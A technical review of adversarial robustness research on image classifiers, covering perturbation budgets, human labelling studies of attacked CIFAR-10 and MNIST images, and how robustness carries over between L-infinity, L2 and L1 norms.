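The gap between the best and worst purifiers is 38 points at 4/255, three points (15 pictures) at 8/255, and zero at 16/255. Wang and colleagues use 4/255 for their main results because, they argue, a large change may damage a picture so much that many classifiers fail on it for no shared reason, which makes an attack look more general than it is.

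The budget that best separates defenses thus depends on how strong the defenses are. On CIFAR-10 it has probably risen since 2017, because the best networks then resisted the known attacks at 8/255 on fewer than half of the test images and now resist them on nearly three quarters.

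## Whether the budget matches what people see

By convention, a network's answer for an altered image counts as an error if it differs from the original label. This is fair only if that label still fits the altered image. Most researchers assume it does, though some lower the budget when they doubt it. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, follows earlier papers in using 8/255 on most datasets, but uses 3/255 on TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images, partly to avoid changing their true labels.

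In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers spotted altered images more than half the time at 4/255 and above, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. The paper suggests that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable for the attack to count as a success. But someone who notices odd noise in a photograph of a horse may still see a horse, and the standard test's scoring requires only that the original label still fit.

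The scoring depends on the smallest change that would make people see a different class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this for an image x with label y as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people assign } x+\delta \text{ to a class other than } y\}.$$

The scoring is fair for an image only if this distance is greater than 8/255. Even then it may be unfair, because a smaller change might make the picture unrecognizable to people.

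### How far apart the classes are

Nobody can compute ε* directly, since it depends on human judgement, but researchers can measure the distance between photographs of different classes. Risse and colleagues found a minimum of 0.27, or about 69 steps of 1/255, among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a minimum of 0.212, or 54 steps, across the whole training set, and 0.220, or 56 steps, between a test image and a training image of another class. These distances are about seven to nine times the budget. Some datasets have much smaller gaps. In the German traffic-sign images that Risse's group measured, the closest pair was 0.07 apart, or about 18 steps, which is just over twice the budget.

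Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are more than twice the budget apart. Their classifier assigns a picture to the class with the nearest member. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 54 steps apart. If an attacker changes a training image by 8 steps, the result is at most 8 steps from the original and at least 54 − 8 = 46 steps from every training image of another class, so the classifier gets it right. The same reasoning works for any budget below 27 steps.

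Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a training set contains only a sample of them. Yang's team nevertheless conclude that the usual loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods, not from the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against the further assumption that a robust classifier can be learned because one exists. It describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning method can always find a perfectly accurate one, and argues that robustness still does not follow automatically.

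Class separation is also of little use for judging how people see altered images. To turn a photograph of a horse into a particular photograph of a dog, an attacker has to change the background, lighting and pose as well as the animal. Making the horse look like any dog at all may take a much smaller change. The distance to the nearest real photograph of another class is therefore only an upper limit on ε*, whereas justifying the convention requires a lower limit. The classifier in the proof labels every picture within 8 steps of the horse photograph as "horse", even if one looks like a dog.

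### What people see in the attacked images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested people on the attacked images that its best network misclassified. That network leads the leaderboard with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, having misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images at their own pace over several days, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, also labelled the attacked versions.

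The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have correctly labelled the 7,371 attacked images that did not fool the network, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This implies that they correctly labelled about 64% of the images that did fool it, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson's team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, the attack had added features of a dog to an image of a horse, so labellers saw a dog. The rest showed nothing that labellers could clearly recognize. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%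 and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The often-repeated figure of 10% invalid images comes from the human error rate and probably overestimates the damage done by the attack. The three participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so roughly three or four of their 9.5 percentage points of error would have occurred without any attack. The count of 727 may include pictures that were hard to recognize from the start, because the rule was applied only to the attacked versions. All three participants also belonged to the team and knew the dataset well. The team acknowledged the small number of participants and published some of the images as an online quiz.

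In another respect, the study may understate the problem. AutoAttack searched for images that would fool the network, and it fooled people only as a side effect. An attack aimed at people might find misleading changes to many more images, including some of the 7,371 that the network classified correctly. The human score of about 90% is therefore not a robust accuracy as the convention defines it, which would require testing each person on the changes that are worst for them.

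The share of invalid images also depends on the network. Bartoldson's team cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Faint noise can change an ordinary network's answer, so an attack can succeed without producing anything that people would recognize. Most such noise doesn't change a robust network's answer, so a successful attack is more likely to alter features that people also use. The assumption that attacks leave the correct label unchanged may therefore have been fairly safe for the networks of 2017 and become less safe as scores rose.

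*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar case on CIFAR-100. Another team had reported breaking a defense that Fort helped to develop, but their program started each of its 20 rounds from the previous round's output, so changes that should have stayed within 8/255 could reach 160/255. Fort repeated the attack with the correct limit and showed two of the resulting pictures to a lecture audience in November 2024. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same labels as the network, "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea. This evidence is anecdotal, since the audience saw only two pictures and had few options, but it comes from a different network and dataset.

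### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson's team also estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise the leaderboard's scores. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The team estimated E at 0.48 for generated images as good as real ones. They converted the loss L to accuracy with a line fitted to their own networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, which gives an accuracy ceiling of about 90%.

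This ceiling is less precise than it looks. A second formula from the same team puts E at 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of 87%. With unlimited images from one of the generators they used, E is about 0.56 and the ceiling is 84%. Their best network reached 74%, so all these ceilings extrapolate well beyond the scores used to fit the line. In practice, the computation required would stop progress earlier. The team estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind in use in 2024.

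The team point out that the predicted ceiling and the human score are both close to 90%, and they explain the ceiling by the invalid images. The match is suggestive, but the ceiling is a long extrapolation, and the human score depends on the assumption that people make no mistakes on three quarters of the images.

The team's statement that perfect robustness is impossible and the proof by Yang and colleagues that a perfect score is possible on images as well separated as these can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because they can apply to different classifiers. The leaderboard checks answers against the original labels, so a network could score 100% if no change within the budget altered its answers, even a change that makes a horse look like a dog. A network that classified images as people do would get such altered images wrong. A score well above the human level would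 therefore be a reason to suspect that the network does not respond to some changes that people see.

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image its original label, which pushes networks to keep that label even when the perturbation changes what people see. Bartoldson's team applied the ten-step attack used in training to a test photograph of a horse, and the result looked partly like a dog. If the attack does the same to a training image, the network must still learn to call it a horse. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues more generally that when a perturbation changes how likely each class is to be correct but the assigned label stays the same, the training set contains wrong labels, even if every original label was right.

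### Equal distances that look different

A small Lp distance between two images is also neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) examine both conditions in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*.

An image can fall outside the 8/255 budget and still look nearly the same to people as the original. "On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples" shows this with CIFAR-10 photographs that were slightly rotated and shifted. In each of its two examples, the L-infinity distance from the original was at least 0.87, where the maximum is 1, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed.

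To test whether a small norm is sufficient, the researchers recruited 399 people online and asked each to sort 25 pictures into ten classes. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered to fool people as well. The people who saw altered pictures never saw the originals, so they couldn't compare the two to work out the answer. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, the researchers used attacks of the same size for both altered groups, but steered one towards pictures structurally similar to the original and the other towards pictures that were not. For MNIST, a member of the team edited the digits by hand to mislead people. The table shows how often people chose the right class.

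| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the last row, people were 79% accurate on one set of changed pictures and 36% accurate on another, although the changes had the same L-infinity size. The norm alone therefore cannot determine whether a picture keeps its label.

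These results do not show whether the 8/255 budget matches what people see, because the changes tested were larger. A change of 0.1 is 25.5/255, about three times the standard budget, and the L2 changes were twelve times the leaderboard's limit of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues took the 0.1 from Goodfellow's group, whose preprocessed images used a wider range of pixel values, so the original budget may have equalled only about 13/255. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes than theirs.

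Other researchers have looked for a measure that follows human judgement more closely. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, used people's ratings of attacked images to evaluate fifteen existing measures of image quality, on the grounds that the usual norms do not correlate with human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the point at which people first notice a difference between two images, and found that none matched. The closest was the 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes and so falls between L2 and L-infinity, but its results varied a good deal. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a network's internal features, correlated well with how noticeable the changes were.

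Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two of different classes, a program could classify any picture with one labelled example of each class, by choosing the class of the nearest example.

### Robust networks that miss real changes

If ε* is smaller than the budget for some image, people will assign at least one picture within the budget to another class. A fully robust network gets that picture wrong, because it must keep its original answer for every picture within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues call such a picture an invariance adversarial example, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

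*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example from MNIST, in which a network first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can add a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 to a black background, or dim a white stroke to 0.6. People can see both changes, but the network's first step removes them. The network is therefore extremely robust by the usual measure, yet an attacker can make a 1 look like a 4 to people without changing the network's answer.

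In both papers, the search for such pictures does not depend on the classifiers being tested. The program starts with an image of one digit, then slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of a different digit to find the closest match. It then moves each pixel of the original towards the match as far as the budget allows. Tramèr's team also made some pictures by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. The program's changes made people see a different digit in 21% of cases at a budget of 0.3 and in 37% at 0.4. The handmade changes did so in 26% and 88% of cases at the same budgets.

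The result at 0.3 shows that the distance between classes is no guide to what people see. Yang's team found that the closest MNIST training images of different classes differ by 0.737 at the pixel where they differ most, so a perfect classifier exists for any budget up to about 0.37. Yet changes of 0.3 made people see a different digit about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

Robust networks often missed these changes. One defense was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits for any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that budget, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original labels, and many of those no longer fitted the changed pictures.

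Tramèr and colleagues then compared networks on the pictures that had changed people's answers. At a budget of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of them, and one trained with PGD at 0.3 agreed on 16%. At 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. The comparison at 0.3 is fragile, because few pictures changed people's answers at that budget, and in the 2019 version of the study the undefended network also scored 0%. Better evidence comes from the team's series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, which agreed with people less as the training budget increased.

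They suggest that training allows this because the dataset contains few pictures that would reveal the fault. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps to identify the 8s in MNIST, even when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, but a shape can have that many bright pixels without being an 8. When they also rotated and shifted the training digits, the robust networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network.

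### How much of this applies at 8/255

The MNIST experiments used budgets far larger than 8/255. A budget of 0.3 is 77 steps, about 40% of the smallest distance between MNIST classes, and 0.4 is 102 steps, about 54%. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is about 15% of the smallest distance between classes, so the MNIST percentages cannot be applied there.

Tramèr's team give examples from natural images only at budgets larger than 8/255. They cite work in which changes of 32/255 could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, and they warn that defenses trained for budgets that large may already ignore changes that matter. They also cite a 16/255 change that can make a cat in ImageNet look like a shower curtain. They expected the problem to spread to other datasets once networks became robust enough.

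The human study by Bartoldson's team is the most direct evidence at 8/255, and it points to a different fault. When the attack made a horse look like a dog, the network and most of the people said "dog". The network was responding to a real change, but the leaderboard counted its answer as an error. This understates the top network's robustness by about six points, by the team's own estimate. It could also distort comparisons with other networks, since the attack produces different pictures for each one. Removing the same 727 images from every network's test would not solve this, because those pictures came from attacks on a single network.

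Excessive invariance would appear among the other 7,371 images, where the network's answer didn't change. Some of them may have neighbours within 8/255 that people would label differently, but AutoAttack searches only for images that change the network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues also doubt that one budget can suit every image, because some pairs of digits were much easier to turn into each other than others. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a network's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes affects this failure.

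## Whether robustness carries over to other norms

Researchers who test CIFAR-10 networks in other norms usually allow changes of up to 0.5 in the L2 norm or up to 12 in the L1 norm. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) note that researchers choose such budgets so that none of the three sets of allowed changes contains another. A network can therefore do well at 8/255 and badly in the other two tests.

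### How the budgets overlap

Each budget allows a different trade between changing one value a lot and changing all 3,072 values a little.

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| L2, 0.5 | 127 steps | 2.3 steps |
| L1, 12 | 255 steps | Just under 1 step |

When an L-infinity attacker moves all 3,072 values in an image by 8 steps, the change has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. That is three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. Its L1 size is about 96, eight times the L1 budget of 12. But the L-infinity attacker can't move any value by more than 8 steps, while the L2 attacker can move one value halfway across the scale and the L1 attacker can take twelve values from black to full brightness.

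A network that withstands every change within the 8/255 L-infinity budget is guaranteed to withstand L2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.031, because a slightly larger L2 change could fall entirely on one input value and exceed the L-infinity limit. That is about a sixteenth of the L2 budget of 0.5. The L1 guarantee is also 0.031, less than a 380th of the L1 budget of 12. Any robustness beyond these sizes has to be shown by experiment.

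A linear classifier gives some idea of what to expect. An L-infinity attacker can shift its output by 8/255 times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, an L2 attacker by 0.5 times the square root of the sum of their squares, and an L1 attacker by up to 12 times the largest weight. Suppose twelve input values have a weight of 20 and the other 3,060 have a weight of 1. The L-infinity attacker can then shift the output by about 104 and the L2 attacker by about 44. The L1 attacker can shift it by 240 if the twelve heavily weighted values each have room to move across the whole scale, and by 126 if they start in the middle.

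The L-infinity attacker's power depends only on the sum of the weights, so training against it doesn't prevent the classifier from relying heavily on a few values. Deep networks aren't linear, but this example suggests that L-infinity training should improve robustness a good deal in the L2 norm and much less in the L1 norm.

### A case where no classifier resists both

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that L-infinity and L1 robustness can be incompatible. Their data have two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

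$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature follows a bell curve whose centre is shifted towards the label by η. With d = 3,072 and α = 2, η is only 0.036, so one weak feature is almost useless by itself. But the sum of all the weak features has the same sign as the label 97.7% of the time.

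An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.072, can move every weak feature from its own class's bell curve to the other's. The sum of the weak features then has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. This attacker can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which takes a change of at least 1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2. That sum averages about 111 in the right direction, so it still has the right sign about 97.5% of the time.

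A classifier can therefore resist the L-infinity attacker by using the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by using the weak ones, but not both. An input whose strong feature fits class +1 and whose weak features fit class −1 may have started in class +1 and had its weak features shifted by the L-infinity attacker, or started in class −1 and had its strong feature flipped by the L1 attacker. Both routes produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one origin is wrong for the other. The classifier's error rates against the two attackers must therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

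The results for photographs are much less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an L1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. They tested each network on 1,000 images. The last column of the table gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack type.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
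|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worse loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could reach 66.2% union accuracy, the lower of the two single-norm networks' accuracies in their own norms. The best network reached 61.1%, so the conflict lowered union accuracy by about five points. Training only for L-infinity lowered it far more, because that network had only 16.4% accuracy against L1 attacks. The network trained only for L1 had 53.4% accuracy against L-infinity attacks.

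Some of the five-point loss may come from a shortage of data. The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that they memorized more because they could not find features that resist both. They also tried an attacker who combines a scaled-down L-infinity change with a scaled-down L1 change. For a linear classifier, they prove, such mixtures are no more dangerous than the two separate attacks. On CIFAR-10 the mixtures lowered the best network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that the network is close to linear near the test images. (The paper proves a similar conflict between L-infinity noise and rotations.)

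### Misleading early tests on handwritten digits

Mądry's group tested their own networks in the L2 norm in 2017. Their MNIST network, trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, still had quite good accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 4.5. They noted that changes this large could confuse even a person. L-infinity training therefore seemed to give a great deal of L2 robustness as well.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, got a very different result. They used three ordinary networks to find changes to digits with small L1 and L2 sizes, then showed the altered digits to the robust network, whose gradients they had not used. With one setting, 94.5% of the altered digits fooled it. The changes had an average L2 size of 4.2, below the size at which the developers had found good accuracy. The largest pixel change in each digit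 averaged 0.97, about three times the L-infinity budget, so the attack did not refute the developers' L-infinity claim.

The explanation lies in how the network resists L-infinity changes. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a similar network, they found that its first layer had learned filters of the form

$$z = \max\big(0,\ \alpha(x-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where x is a pixel value and ε is the training budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. No change of up to 0.3 to such a pixel has any effect on z, which makes this an excellent defense in the L-infinity norm. An L2 or L1 attacker can raise a few pixels above 0.3 and switch the filters on. But at the original image the gradient through these filters is zero, so PGD gets no information about which pixels to raise.

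Tramèr and Boneh therefore added attacks that use only the network's outputs. Accuracy fell to 11.3% at an L2 budget of 2 and 12.1% at an L1 budget of 10. Tramèr and Boneh write that Schott and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that gradient attacks overestimated the robustness of such networks in other norms. Schott's group had built an alternative that models how each digit looks. Later summaries disagree about which norms it is robust in. Croce and Hein list L0, L2 and L-infinity, while Tramèr and Boneh write that each of the group's models was robust in either L2 or L-infinity but not both.

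### CIFAR-10 networks in the L2, L1 and L0 norms

Results on CIFAR-10 are more consistent. The table lists networks trained only against L-infinity attacks, with the test budget beside each score. It includes the MNIST results for comparison.

| Network | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's group, attacked by Sharma and Chen | 89.3% at 0.3 | About 6% at 4.2 on average | About 6% at 34 on average | – |
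| MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh | 91.1% at 0.3 | 11.3% at 2 | 12.1% at 10 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh | 71.0% at 4/255 | – | 16.4% at 7.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom's group | 51.0% at 8/255 | 59.3% at 0.5 | 4.7% at 12 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal's group, 2020 | 65.6% at 8/255 | 66.9% at 0.5 | 8.1% at 12 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Cui's group | 67.8% at 8/255 | 70.9% at 0.5 | 10.3% at 12 | 37.4 |

The scores for the Gowal network come from Croce and Hein, who used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the Engstrom and Cui networks. Each study used 1,000 test images. Croce and Hein also measured 50.9%, 59.4% and 5.0% for a network from Engstrom's group, close to the scores Scionis and colleagues reported.

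AutoAttack has no L0 version, so the last column gives Scionis and colleagues' all-budget index, which has a maximum of 100. The best network trained for the L0 norm reaches 72.2. Croce and Hein also tried an attack that changes a limited number of pixels. Against it, a network trained for L-infinity kept 7.3% accuracy, one trained for L1 kept 40.9%, and an ordinary one kept 0.1%.

L-infinity training thus gives L2 robustness far beyond the guaranteed 0.031 but very little L1 or L0 robustness, which fits the pattern in the linear example. The L2 budget of 0.5 is fairly mild for these networks, since most of them score higher in the L2 test than at 8/255. A larger L2 budget would make the carry-over look weaker.

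L2 training gives a more even result. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks of the same design from Rade's group:

| Trained for | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |

The L2-trained network loses 13.5 points in the standard test but gains almost 38 points against L1 attacks. It is the better choice when the attacker's norm is unknown, although it ranks well behind at 8/255. Training only for L0 robustness is a worse compromise. Two networks trained this way had 0.0% accuracy at 8/255 and at most 7.4% in the L2 test.

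### How reliable the L1 scores are

L1 attacks are harder to build than L-infinity attacks. The steepest L1 step puts the whole change on the value with the largest gradient, so a direct version of PGD would alter only one of the 3,072 values per step. To speed this up, Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE, which changes a chosen percentage of the values in each step, picking those with the largest gradients. AutoAttack later gained an L1 version of PGD called APGD-L1.

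Researchers also use different $\ell_1$ budgets. On CIFAR-10, studies have used 12 and 7.8, while Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) mainly used 4 in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* On ImageNet, Shirian and colleagues mainly used 20, Scionis and colleagues used 40, and Croce and Hein used 255. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard has no $\ell_1$ ranking to encourage a common budget.

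Shirian and colleagues asked whether L1 attacks really need large changes to a few values. They kept the total L1 budget B but added a limit c on each value:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c.$$

They then lowered c from 1, which imposes no limit, through 64/255 and smaller values down to 2/255. On ordinary networks the limit made little difference. With B = 4, APGD-L1 fooled one CIFAR-10 network on 96.9% of the images it had classified correctly, and still fooled it on 93.0% when no value could change by more than 8/255. In each of 18 combinations of ordinary networks, datasets and attacks, a limit of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success.

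Against a CIFAR-10 network trained for L-infinity robustness, however, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success even at the loosest limit tested, 64/255. L-infinity training had apparently removed much of the network's weakness to small, widely spread changes, leaving an L1 attacker to rely on large ones. Networks trained for L1 or for several norms fell in between, with APGD-L1 losing no more than 5% of its success at limits down to 32/255 and 64/255 respectively. The pattern depends on the attack, since SLIDE stayed within the 5% loss against the L-infinity-trained network at 64/255.

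The study also gives reasons to treat L1 scores with caution. On an ImageNet version of the L-infinity-trained network, with the same budget, APGD-L1 succeeded on 20.8% of images and SLIDE on only 6.0%. On an ordinary vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images with no limit and 78.8% with a limit of 32/255. Every change that satisfies the limit is also allowed without it, so the unlimited search must have missed successful changes for at least 15% of images. More attempts narrowed a similar gap on another network but did not close it.

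Scionis and colleagues found the same weakness by tripling the computation for their attacks. The L1 results improved most and the L-infinity results least, which they think is because the L-infinity attacks were already close to their limit. The L1 scores of L-infinity-trained networks may therefore still be too high.

### Training against several norms

The most direct remedy is to train against all the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. One trains on the most damaging attacked version of each image, and the other averages the loss over all the attacked versions. Both run every attack on every training image, so training against three norms takes about three times as long as training against one.

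Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, chose among the norms inside the attack instead. At each step, their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes the gradient once, tries an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 move, and keeps whichever raises the loss most, so one altered image can combine different kinds of moves. They wanted to minimize the worst loss over the three norms directly, without favouring one at the expense of the others. Training with MSD takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training.

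Croce and Hein found that the L2 attack is largely unnecessary, even though robustness to the L-infinity and L1 budgets does not seem to guarantee robustness to the L2 one. For example, an attacker could change one value by 9 steps and all the others by 1 step. The largest change would exceed the L-infinity budget of 8 steps, and the total of 3,080 steps would exceed the L1 budget of 3,060, yet the L2 length would be only 0.22.

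For a linear classifier the guarantee is much better. Suppose the classifier gives k values a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. The most that each attacker can shift its output is

$$\text{L-infinity: } k\,\varepsilon_\infty, \qquad \text{L1: } \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{L2: } \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_2.$$

With the usual budgets, the L-infinity and L1 attackers are equally strong when k is about 382, and each can shift the output by 12. An L2 attacker needs a budget of 12/√382, or about 0.61, to do the same. The L1 attacker is stronger when k is smaller and the L-infinity attacker is stronger when k is larger, and in both cases the L2 attacker would need more than 0.61 to match the stronger one. Since the usual L2 budget is 0.5, a linear classifier of this kind that resists the L-infinity and L1 attackers also resists the L2 attacker.

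The convex hull of the permitted L-infinity and L1 changes contains every weighted average of a change from each set. A linear classifier that is safe on both sets is safe on the whole hull, which includes every change with an L2 size up to about 0.61. Croce and Hein could not prove this for deep networks, so they tested it experimentally. When they trained on the worst of three attacks, the L2 attack was almost never the worst. They also varied the L-infinity and L1 budgets while keeping their product fixed, which keeps the L2 size that the hull covers nearly constant. The resulting networks had similar L2 robustness.

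Their own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), therefore runs only one attack per batch, either L-infinity or L1. It more often uses the norm in which the network is currently making more errors. The table shows their results for a small network, a ResNet-18, trained from scratch at the usual three budgets.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
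| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| One of three norms at random | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Average over norms | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst norm | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
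| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training on the worst norm lowers accuracy by 2.4 points at 8/255 and 3.6 points on unaltered images, but it raises L1 accuracy by 42 points and union accuracy by almost 38. The other methods lose between three and eight points at 8/255. Training on the worst norm is well worthwhile by any measure that includes L1 attacks, but a team that wants a high place on the 8/255 leaderboard has no reason to do it.

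Croce and Hein then showed that brief further training with E-AT can raise an existing network's union accuracy. Three passes through the CIFAR-10 training images raised the union accuracy of the large 2020 network by Gowal's group from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 65.6% to 54.3%, about the same as that of TRADES in 2019. On ImageNet, one pass raised the union accuracy of an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7% and lowered its L-infinity accuracy by 2.5 points.

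Progress since then has been slow. *RAMP* (2024) adds a loss term that encourages a network's raw outputs to be similar under different attacks, and uses information from ordinary training to protect accuracy on unaltered images. It reaches 44.6% union accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, barely above the 44.0% in the table, and up to 53.3% with fine-tuning. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to specialized parts of a network, reaches 18.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), like E-AT, trains with L-infinity and L1 attacks, choosing one for each batch.

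Union scores are comparable only when they use the same budgets and the same definition of "union". *S2O* (2026) combines its method with RAMP and reports the best union accuracy at two sets of budgets. One lowers the L-infinity budget to 2/255, and the other keeps it at 8/255 but raises the L2 budget to 1.5, well beyond the 0.61 that the convex-hull argument covers. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of the L-infinity and L2 scores. By that definition, the L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 in the table would score 53.9% instead of 6.3%. Broader benchmarks, such as *MultiRobustBench* (2023), also include attacks that no norm describes well.

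### Whether the leaderboard's gains carried over

Among the 11 L-infinity-trained networks with some robustness at 8/255 in the study by Scionis and colleagues, those with higher scores at 8/255 also tended to have higher L2 scores. Each additional point at 8/255 was associated with about 0.6 additional points in the L2 test, and the correlation was 0.87. The correlation between 8/255 and L1 scores was 0.03, and the network with the best L1 score (16.5%) had the second-lowest score at 8/255 (51.1%).

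The gains since 2020 follow this pattern. The large 2020 network by Gowal's group scored 65.6% at 8/255, 66.9% in L2 and 8.1% in L1. The two newer networks that lead the standard test in the 2026 study both score 67.8% at 8/255, about 71% in L2 and between 10% and 11.3% in L1. The L2 gain of about four points is modest but probably real. The L1 gain is only two or three points from a very low base, and it is hard to attribute to progress at 8/255 because scores at 8/255 and in L1 are not correlated across the 11 networks. Neither study includes the leaderboard's current top entry.

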